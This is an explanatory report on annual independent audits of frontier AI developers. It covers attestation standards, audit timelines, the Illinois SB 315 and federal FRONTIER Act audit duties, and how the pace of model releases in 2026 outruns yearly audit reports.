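# Annual audits of frontier AI developers and the pace of model releases

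## What does an annual attestation of a frontier AI developer consist of?

An annual attestation of a frontier AI developer is an independent auditor's written conclusion on whether the company kept its safety commitments over a stated year. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. They set out their main commitments in a frontier AI framework, a published protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Some laws and proposals, including the Illinois audit duty, call for an outside auditor to check whether developers keep these commitments.

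Attestation comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AT Section 101* lists possible subjects of an attestation, including the square footage of a building, a company's internal controls and its compliance with a law. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has its own US attestation standards, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standard, ISAE 3000. The AICPA based its core sections on ISAE 3000 (Journal of Accountancy, *Clarified attestation standards issued*, 2016), so the basic concepts are much the same everywhere. None of these standards was written for AI. The AICPA proposed a revision in February 2026, but the new subject-specific sections deal with sustainability reporting, and the revision would apply only to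 engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029 (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). For now, an auditor of AI safety commitments would work from the general rules and the existing section on compliance.

### Parties, criteria and evidence

An attestation involves three parties. The *responsible party*, here the developer's management, answers for whatever is under examination. The *practitioner* is the auditor. The *intended users* are the people the auditor writes for, such as a regulator, business customers or investors. In the IAASB's definition, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the practitioner gathers evidence for a conclusion that should give those users more confidence than management's word alone.

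An attestation normally begins with management signing an *assertion*. The AICPA's glossary, reprinted in O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms*, defines this as any declaration about whether the subject matter accords with the criteria. A developer might declare, for instance, that "from January to December we followed our framework". The auditor then tests the assertion. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor may also report directly on the company's conduct, but should ordinarily still obtain a written assertion. If the developer is the client and refuses to sign one, the auditor must treat the refusal as a limit on the scope of the work.

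The *criteria* are the standard the auditor measures against: a statute, the developer's own framework, or both. They need to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant. The PCAOB lets a company write its own criteria, but the auditor must judge whether they have these qualities, and should turn the job down if they are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily reach similar results with them. For example, two auditors can agree on whether a developer kept a commitment that a safety committee will approve test results in writing before any customer gets access, but they will struggle to agree on whether it applied "appropriate" safeguards until someone specifies what is appropriate. This requirement is the same at every level of assurance. The criteria also have to be available to the report's users. If only some parties can see them, the auditor must restrict the report to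 those parties, so a developer that wants a public report needs public criteria.

The PCAOB presumes that evidence from independent sources outside a company gives more assurance than evidence from inside it, and that evidence auditors observe or compute themselves is more persuasive than evidence they obtain indirectly. First-hand checking is especially important at an AI developer because the developer holds most of the relevant records itself. An auditor might, for example, pull the deployment log instead of accepting a spreadsheet made from it. The auditor need not be an AI expert, because specialists can do part of the work if the auditor knows enough to set their task and judge the result.

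### Reasonable and limited assurance

An attestation can give one of two levels of assurance, depending on how much work the auditor does. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the developer complied with its framework in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. US standards call reasonable-assurance work an "examination" and limited-assurance work a "review".

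Suppose a developer claims that every model it released passed its tests before launch. In a review, which generally consists of inquiries and analytical comparisons, the auditor might interview the head of safety and compare the number of releases with the number of test reports. In an examination, the auditor would also read the reports, and might find that two of them are dated after launch. Whether this changes the auditor's opinion depends on *materiality*, meaning whether the lapse would influence a reasonable person. Materiality doesn't depend only on the number of lapses, so one skipped bioweapons test out of forty could well be material even if three late memos are not.

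Auditors also sell a weaker engagement, called *agreed-upon procedures*, in which they carry out specified steps and list what they found. They give no overall opinion, and only specified parties may use the report.

Even under reasonable assurance, a company that set out to deceive its auditor might succeed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale for AI that accounts for this risk, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at AAL-4. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

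### A single date or a whole period

An auditor can give a *point-in-time opinion*, which covers how things stood on one date, or a *period opinion*, which covers whether controls worked throughout a stated span. A *control* is any procedure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a required sign-off before release. SOC 2 reports, which technology companies commission to show customers that they run their systems securely, come in both forms. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers both their design and whether they operated effectively over a period.

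METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, has a Type 1 report on its own testing platform. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance concludes that the security controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively on that date. A Type 1 opinion doesn't cover whether they did. For example, METR's procedures include a quarterly review of who has access to its systems. For a Type 1 opinion, the auditor asks whether such a review is in place and would work if carried out. For a Type 2 opinion, the auditor would want to see the reviews from the period and would note any that were missing.

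ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), an example of the longer form, covers the IT company's security controls from August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

Frontier developers already buy period opinions, though on other subjects. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists Type 2 reports for two consecutive periods, January 1 to June 30, 2025 and July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. The criteria are security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. A customer can learn from such a report how OpenAI protects data, but not whether OpenAI tested a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

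"Annual" describes only how often the report comes out. A yearly report can carry either sort of opinion, and an opinion on a single day would not cover the developer's conduct on the other 364.

### One audit cycle

The example below is a developer whose audited year is 2027 and whose auditor will give a period opinion. The dates are invented, but the three months from the end of the year to publication are in line with real SOC 2 reports.

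| When | Stage | Position relative to the audited year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Engagement | Before it |
| December 2026 to February 2027 | Planning | Straddles the start |
| March to December 2027 | Fieldwork and first tests of controls | Inside it |
| January to February 2028 | Tests of controls for late 2027 | After it, looking back |
| Early March 2028 | Draft report | After it |
| Late March 2028 | Signed report | After it |
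| March 31, 2028 | Publication | End of the report lag |

At the engagement stage, the auditor and the developer agree on the objectives and on who is responsible for what, preferably in writing. An auditor who believes they have not reached this agreement should decline the work. During planning, the auditor settles the criteria, forms a preliminary view of what would count as material, and judges where failures are most likely. At an AI developer, the likeliest place might be a rushed launch, or a model that staff used internally for months before anyone outside saw it.

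During fieldwork, the auditor gathers evidence by reviewing documents, conducting interviews, and following one release from the first test to the launch. To support an opinion on the whole year, the auditor also tests controls. For each control tested, the auditor lists the occasions when it should have operated and checks some or all of them for proof that it did. If a named executive must approve each release, and there were thirty releases, the auditor might ask for all thirty approvals.

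The auditor then drafts a report. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in the draft, without undue influence over the conclusions. Auditors usually also seek a *representation letter*, in which management confirms that it has disclosed everything it knows that contradicts its assertion, and any later event that would materially affect the matter under audit. If management withholds representations the auditor considers necessary, the auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion in an examination. The auditor may instead give a qualified opinion (that the company complied, except in certain matters), decline to give an opinion, or withdraw. An adverse opinion, by contrast, means that the auditor has the evidence it needs and has found that the company did not meet the criteria.

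Signing the report and publishing it are separate decisions. Insight Assurance restricted its report on METR to METR's management and to users, business partners, regulators and others with enough knowledge to interpret it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted version, and giving the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

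In the example, the conclusion covers only January 1 to December 31, 2027. The *report lag* is the time from the end of that period to publication on March 31. Real lags vary. Insight Assurance signed the METR report on December 16, 2025, 137 days after the single date it covers, so the lag to publication was at least that long. The ANS report appeared in October 2025, between two and three months after its period closed. The information keeps aging after publication, until the next report replaces it. The developer's next report would come out at the end of March 2029, and just before then the last day covered by the latest public conclusion would be almost fifteen months in the past. Auditors attach a warning about projecting such conclusions forward.

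### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need non-public material, including governance records, training details and interviews with staff, because developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to judge a safety claim. For an attestation about a framework, the auditor would probably start by breaking the framework down into commitments that someone can check. If the developer revised it during the year, the auditor would have to establish which version applied when and whether the report makes the change clear.

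The auditor next checks the records of the *release gate*, the set of tests and approvals a model must pass before deployment. They should begin with the deployment log and ask for the approval behind each entry. A model that bypassed the gate has no approval file, so an auditor who began with those files would miss it.

The auditor can compare the developer's *transparency reports*, the documents it publishes with new or substantially modified models, with the underlying test results. Under the international standard, omissions count as misstatements, so a report in which every sentence is true can still fail if the developer left out a bad result. Access logs show who could reach the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and who was using the model before release. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders,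 which is one reason they want audits of whole organisations.

Interviews are weak evidence on their own because the staff work for the company under audit, but they help auditors decide where to look. For example, if an engineer mentions pressure to sign off early, the auditor has reason to check that week's records.

An audit can also leave out the controls of a company's suppliers. METR runs its platform on Amazon's cloud, and its auditor, Insight Assurance, did not examine Amazon's controls but assumed that they worked. The attestation of a developer that rents its data centres could have a similar gap, which readers would find only in the scope section.

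### Audits and model evaluations

People use "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws) almost interchangeably, and Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns that this can lead to laws that do not do what their drafters wanted. A technical evaluation measures the model itself. Testers might give it a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the evaluations it had promised, at the promised time, and acted on the results. METR, for example, evaluates models, while Insight Assurance examined the security of the platform METR uses and gave no opinion on whether METR's measurements are right.

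A developer might release a harmless model in breach of its own rules, or follow a weak framework exactly and release a dangerous one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) therefore distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risk. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews by then. Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI auditing" more broadly, to cover both checking a company's claims and judging its systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice.

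Bogen gives the example of narrow audits under New York City's Local Law 144, in which independent auditors measure a specific bias metric in automated hiring tools. The results are easy to compare across companies, but auditors who look only at that metric are unlikely to discover a new form of discrimination. An auditor who checks a developer against its framework is similarly unlikely to discover risks that the framework leaves out.

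An annual attestation is a conclusion about a company's conduct over a period that ended before the report came out. Frontier developers release or change models every few weeks or months, so much of what the public is using when it reads the report may not have existed during the audit.

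## How often do current laws and proposals require an audit?

Illinois was the first state to require an annual independent audit of frontier AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require annual audits nationwide and add reports at least every six months for the largest companies. Other duties in these and similar laws have no fixed interval and apply when a developer releases a model, changes one or has a serious accident. Most of these duties require the developer to publish or report something but don't require anyone else to check it.

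### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

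The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start of both the framework duty and the audit duty. From that date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report has to cover three main things:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
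- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Those 30 days are the only deadline between hiring the auditor and publishing the result. The legislature did not specify what period the audit must cover, whether the auditor should give an opinion on a single date or on a whole period, or when the auditor must finish. On a literal reading, a developer could hire its auditor in December 2028 to examine calendar year 2028, receive the report in June 2029 and publish it in July. A model released in January 2028 would have been in use for eighteen months before the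 public saw any audit finding on how the developer handled its release. A developer could move much faster, but the framework duty only begins in 2028, so no report on a full year under that duty can appear before 2029.

The Act also doesn't define "substantially complied". If a developer had to publish twelve reports in a year and published eleven, two competent auditors could disagree about whether it had substantially complied, so an auditor would have to define the term first. The duty to list material deviations helps a little, since a reader might learn of the missing report even if the overall finding is favorable.

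A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, so the deviations an auditor lists could give the attorney general a reason to investigate.

### Transparency reports at each release

Illinois relies on transparency reports for individual models. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this information in the system card, the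 technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

This duty applies to each release, so ten releases require ten reports. However, nobody outside the company has to read the report before the model is released, and a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The developer also decides, using a method described in its own framework, which changes are substantial enough to need a report.

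The Act sets no later start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be required once the law takes effect in January 2027, a year before the audits. The start date for the risk summaries is less clear, because they describe assessments under a framework that the Act doesn't require until 2028.

Some other deadlines are shorter. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the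 risks from their internal use of models.

### Does the Illinois auditor check the transparency reports?

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. Wilson Sonsini describes a narrower audit of the Act's "AI framework requirements". If that phrase covered only the duty to write and follow a framework, an auditor might never have to compare a transparency report with the test results behind it.

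Section 10(d) of the enacted text requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. This doesn't quite match either description. The narrow description may come from the section's title, "Frontier AI framework", but the section contains several other duties.

| Inside Section 10, so within the audit | Outside Section 10 |
|---|---|
| Writing, publishing and following a framework | Reporting critical safety incidents (Section 15) |
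| Reviewing the framework yearly and publishing material changes | Filing a disclosure statement with the state (Section 18) |
| Publishing a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Protecting whistleblowers (Section 20) |
| Sending the state summaries of internal-use risk | |
| Making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | |

The Illinois General Assembly probably chose these words deliberately. In the same subsection, it gave auditors access to unredacted materials published under "this Act", so it distinguished between the section and the whole law.

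Section 17 provides some evidence for the broad reading. It lets developers comply with certain federal rules in place of the Illinois ones, provided that those rules include audits of catastrophic-risk assessment *and* critical safety incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This suggests that at least one drafter thought the Illinois audit covered incident reports. But Section 10(d) should prevail because it defines what the auditor examines, while Section 17 defines which federal rules can replace the Act.

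The difference is smaller in practice, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer reports an incident after ten days. This breaches the 72-hour rule in Section 15, which the audit doesn't cover. But if the developer's framework also promises a report within 72 hours, the delay breaches the framework too, and the auditor has to consider it.

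For transparency reports, the text settles the matter. Illinois auditors do have to check them. For each release in the audited period, an auditor can ask whether the report was online by launch, whether it had all the required summaries, and whether those summaries match the underlying results. The ban on misleading statements is part of Section 10 too, so the audit extends to whether a report was accurate. (The ban has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.)

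All of this checking can happen after launch, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to test any model. Illinois requires an entity-level attestation, in which the auditor reaches a conclusion about the company and reviews the paperwork for its models in the process. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to "third-party audits of AI models", and Morrison Foerster uses a similar phrase. Both phrases could mislead readers into thinking that each model gets its own audit.

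### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two tiers of audit based on a company's size over the previous 36 months. A *large* frontier developer had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

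The federal proposal would require every large developer to have a yearly compliance audit, starting within a year of enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Much of the wording is nearly identical to the Illinois provision, including the finding on substantial compliance and the 30 days for publication. But the federal auditor would check the developer's compliance with its own published framework, whereas the Illinois auditor checks its compliance with everything in Section 10.

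Because the auditor's criteria would come from the developer's framework, the federal transparency reports would fall mostly outside the yearly audit. The bill requires a report for each new or substantially modified model and bans knowingly false statements in these reports, but those duties come from the statute. An auditor could check that the developer carried out the risk assessments promised in its framework for a new model. The auditor would have no clear duty to check that the developer described the results honestly to the public, unless the framework included a promise to do so.

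### Reports every six months for the largest developers

A very large developer would have to do all of this and also hire an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Models that a company uses only internally would also be covered.

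The IVO would assess the developer on an "ongoing" basis and choose how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing, but it would have to report at least once every six months. Each report would have to state the period it covers, which neither the Illinois audit nor the federal compliance audit requires. The IVO would send the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

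The six-month cycle would take a while to begin. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within one year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with the capacity to do the work. The department would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, but the bill has no deadline for granting the first license.

For example, if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due by June 30, 2027. If the first suitable IVO got its license on October 1, 2027, existing developers would have until October 1, 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the spring of 2029. If no qualified organization applied for a license, developers would never have to hire one.

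### What happens between scheduled reports

The FRONTIER Act would allow two kinds of event-triggered review of very large developers. One is an *ad hoc assessment*, which the Commerce Department could order at any time to validate earlier findings, check on corrective action, or monitor a significant change in risk. The bill gives critical safety incidents and substantial modifications as examples of such changes, but an official would still have to order the assessment.

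The IVO would have to file a *supplemental report*, without any action by an official, within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, that the corrective actions it recommended are no longer enough, or that something the developer told the department is no longer accurate. New information, new capabilities or material changes to a model could lead to such a determination.

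The seven days start when the IVO makes its determination, so the speed of the process depends on how soon the IVO examines a new model, and the bill sets no deadline for that examination. The duty of ongoing assessment implies that an IVO can't ignore a major release for months, but a busy one might take several weeks to make a determination.

The dates below are invented, and they assume that everyone uses all the time the bill allows.

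| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO files a scheduled report with a favorable finding |
| April 10 | The developer releases a new model |
| April 24 | The IVO determines that its favorable finding no longer holds |
| May 1 | The IVO sends a supplemental report to the developer and the Commerce Department |
| May 8 | The developer tells the IVO how it will respond |
| May 15 | The IVO gives its opinion on that response |
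| May 22 | The developer sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the department |
| September 1 | The IVO files its next scheduled report |
| October 1 | The developer publishes a redacted copy of that report |

In this example, the department learns of the problem three weeks after the release, far sooner than it would from a yearly audit. The public might not learn of it until October, because the bill requires publication of the scheduled reports but not the supplemental ones. The bill also exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the department from freedom-of-information requests. From May until the end of September, the developer's website might therefore still show a favorable report that its author had withdrawn.

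An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model.

### Other laws, bills and commitments

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as substantially modeled on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act. DLA Piper also finds the three laws very similar, with the audit duty as the prominent exception. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to produce a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to review their frameworks themselves once a year.

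Two other California bills deal mainly with the supply of auditors, and neither would require frontier developers to be audited every year. SB 813, in the versions legislators debated in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to verify developers that choose to take part. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed timetable for individual models. Signatories give a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. They must update the report when they have reason to think its safety case has materially weakened. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with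 some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

This timetable includes both calendar deadlines and event triggers, so a change in risk must eventually be reported even if there is no new release. The Code generally expects independent evaluators to take part in testing, but the developer writes the Model Report, and no auditor gives a yearly opinion on whether the developer kept its commitments.

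The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord is voluntary. It gives nobody a legal means of holding the companies to whatever audit schedule they choose.

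The table compares the main duties. The FRONTIER Act is a bill, and the EU duties apply to companies that have signed the Code.

| Duty | Trigger | Interval | Unit examined | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Calendar | Yearly from 2028 | The company's compliance with Section 10 | Independent auditor |
| Illinois transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Each release | The model | The yearly auditor, afterwards |
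| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Calendar | Yearly | The company's compliance with its own framework | Independent auditor |
| FRONTIER Act transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Each release | The model | No auditor required |
| FRONTIER Act IVO report | Calendar and the IVO's judgment | At least every six months | The adequacy of the company's risk management | Licensed IVO |
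| FRONTIER Act ad hoc assessment | Order from the Commerce Department | None fixed | Whatever the order covers | Licensed IVO |
| FRONTIER Act supplemental report | The IVO's finding that earlier conclusions no longer hold | Within seven days of that finding | The earlier conclusions | Licensed IVO |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act transparency reports | New or substantially modified model | Each release | The model | No auditor required |
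| EU Model Report | Release, weakened safety case, and calendar | At least every six months for the most capable models | The model | AI Office |
| EU framework assessment | Calendar, or doubt about adequacy | Every 12 months or sooner | The framework | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |

No duty in the table requires an auditor to reach a conclusion about a particular model before the public can use it.

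### Would the FRONTIER Act keep pace?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it can adapt to fast-moving technology. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that Congress must make sure regulation "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to legislators, argues that the bill can adapt because it doesn't write any single testing method into law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any IVO whose work proved inadequate.

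The text would require license applicants to explain how they will keep their benchmarks and methods up to date, and would require the Commerce Department to revoke the license of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete. The department would also review its minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year.

But these provisions are meant to keep *methods* current. An IVO with up-to-date tests could still publish a report in March that doesn't cover a model released in April. The bill's six-month limit, supplemental reports and ad hoc assessments would shorten the wait for information about a new model, considerably for the Commerce Department and less for the public.

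Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also praises a market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, that accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing a license. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by the models they assessed, except where willful misconduct led to death or serious injury. An IVO that was slow to examine a new model would therefore face little risk from lawsuits, though it might lose its license if the model proved to have inadequate safeguards.

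Fathom's own criticism is that the government should have more tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A prompt supplemental report achieves little if the developer can respond with a weak plan. The bill includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that breach certain duties, such as giving the IVO access or submitting a response on time, but a model can be stopped or restricted only when the risk is imminent.

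The most contentious part of the wider legislative package is preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package began in June as a single discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, and that its preemption of state rules on how companies build models drew the most opposition. The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause, which would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits, transparency about catastrophic risk and incident reporting. A state might argue that an existing obligation isn't "new", but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

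In mid-September 2026, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If the bill became law and displaced the Illinois audit, very large developers would face more frequent and more thorough assessments than Illinois requires. Smaller developers already covered by the Illinois law would still be audited yearly, but the audits would cover less. An Illinois auditor must check the reports a developer publishes with each new model, while a federal auditor would have to check them only if the developer's own framework called for it.

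## How many models appear between one audit report and the next?

If a developer releases a new top model every two months, and its auditor reports on each calendar year four months after the year ends, two of its top models will be newer than the audited year when the report comes out. Just before the next report, eight will be. OpenAI and Anthropic both released top models at almost exactly this pace in 2026. If their smaller and cheaper models are included, the number just before the next report rises from eight to about fourteen for OpenAI and nineteen for Anthropic.

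### What OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026

In the table, a "top" model is the most capable one the company had put on general sale so far, judging by the company's own descriptions. Neither company launched a main model in January.

| Developer | Date in 2026 | Model | Days since its last release | Days since its last top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (top) | – | – |
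| Anthropic | February 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | |
| Anthropic | April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 (top) | 58 | 70 |
| Anthropic | May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 (top) | 42 | 42 |
| Anthropic | June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (top) | 12 | 12 |
| Anthropic | June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | |
| Anthropic | July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 | |
| Anthropic | September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (top) | 39 | 84 |
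| Anthropic | September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | |
| Anthropic | September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | |
| Anthropic | October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | |
| Anthropic | November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (top) | 33 | 69 |
| OpenAI | February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex (top) | – | – |
| OpenAI | March 5 | GPT-5.4 (top) | 28 | 28 |
| OpenAI | March 18 | GPT-5.4 mini | 13 | |
| OpenAI | April 23 | GPT-5.5 (top) | 36 | 49 |
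| OpenAI | July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (top) | 77 | 77 |
| OpenAI | September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (top) | 56 | 56 |
| OpenAI | September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | |
| OpenAI | October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 | |
| OpenAI | November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (top) and Sol | 22 | 75 |

Anthropic's dates come from its *Release notes* and, for the November launch, from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most of OpenAI's dates up to July come from its *Model Release Notes*. Brave New Coin gives the date for GPT-5.5, and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) gives the date for Astra. The last three dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions.

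On average, Anthropic released something every 25 days and a top model every 55. OpenAI's averages were 36 and 57 days. Whether two of the models count as top models is debatable. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work, but its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls it "the new leading model", and counting it as a top model would cut Anthropic's average to 46 days. GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly a coding model, and leaving it out would raise OpenAI's average to 64. With or without these changes, each company released a top model every six to ten weeks on average.

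The table leaves out image and voice models, OpenAI's quick "Instant" chat models, and specialist models such as GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only approved life-science customers can use. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates that model to October 30. The table also leaves out two launches without a firm date: the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Claude Mythos Preview, which went to a strictly limited group in early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Counting all these releases would make the average gaps shorter.

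Releases also cluster, which averages don't show. Anthropic went 58 days without a launch in the spring but launched three models in the 15 days from September 22 to October 7. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between November 10 and 18, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched new flagships within ten days of one another. An audit report published on November 8 would have missed all three Gemini models.

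### How quickly the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 has held the lead longest since GPT-4, at just over three months.

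The longest wait in the example above is sixteen months, or about 69 weeks. If each model held the lead for seven weeks, about ten would lead in that time. This count covers the whole industry, and many of the ten would come from companies other than the one under audit. It is therefore more useful for judging whether last year's audits cover the strongest models now on sale than for checking on a single developer.

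The best model's score on the index has risen by about 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before, according to Epoch data reported by AIgazine. At the newer rate, the best available model improves by about 5 points in four months and 20 points in sixteen. Just before the next yearly report, then, the best model would be ahead of the best model of the audited year by about five times the 4-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 162 and 166 in September 2026.

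A straight-line projection like this could easily be off. At the pre-2024 rate, sixteen months would bring only 11 points. In an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures they checked, and attributed it to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The index also measures general ability, so a model could gain 20 points without becoming more dangerous, or gain only two and become able to do something its developer had ruled out.

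### The arithmetic

The number of models that are newer than the audited period depends on three quantities:

- *L*, the report lag
- *t*, the time since publication
- *g*, the average gap between releases.

The time since the audited period ended is *L* + *t*, so the number of newer models is (*L* + *t*) / *g*.

If a report is published four months after the audit and the developer releases a model every two months, the developer will have released (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 models since the audit by publication day. Just before the next yearly report, twelve months later, it will have released (4 + 12) / 2 = 8.

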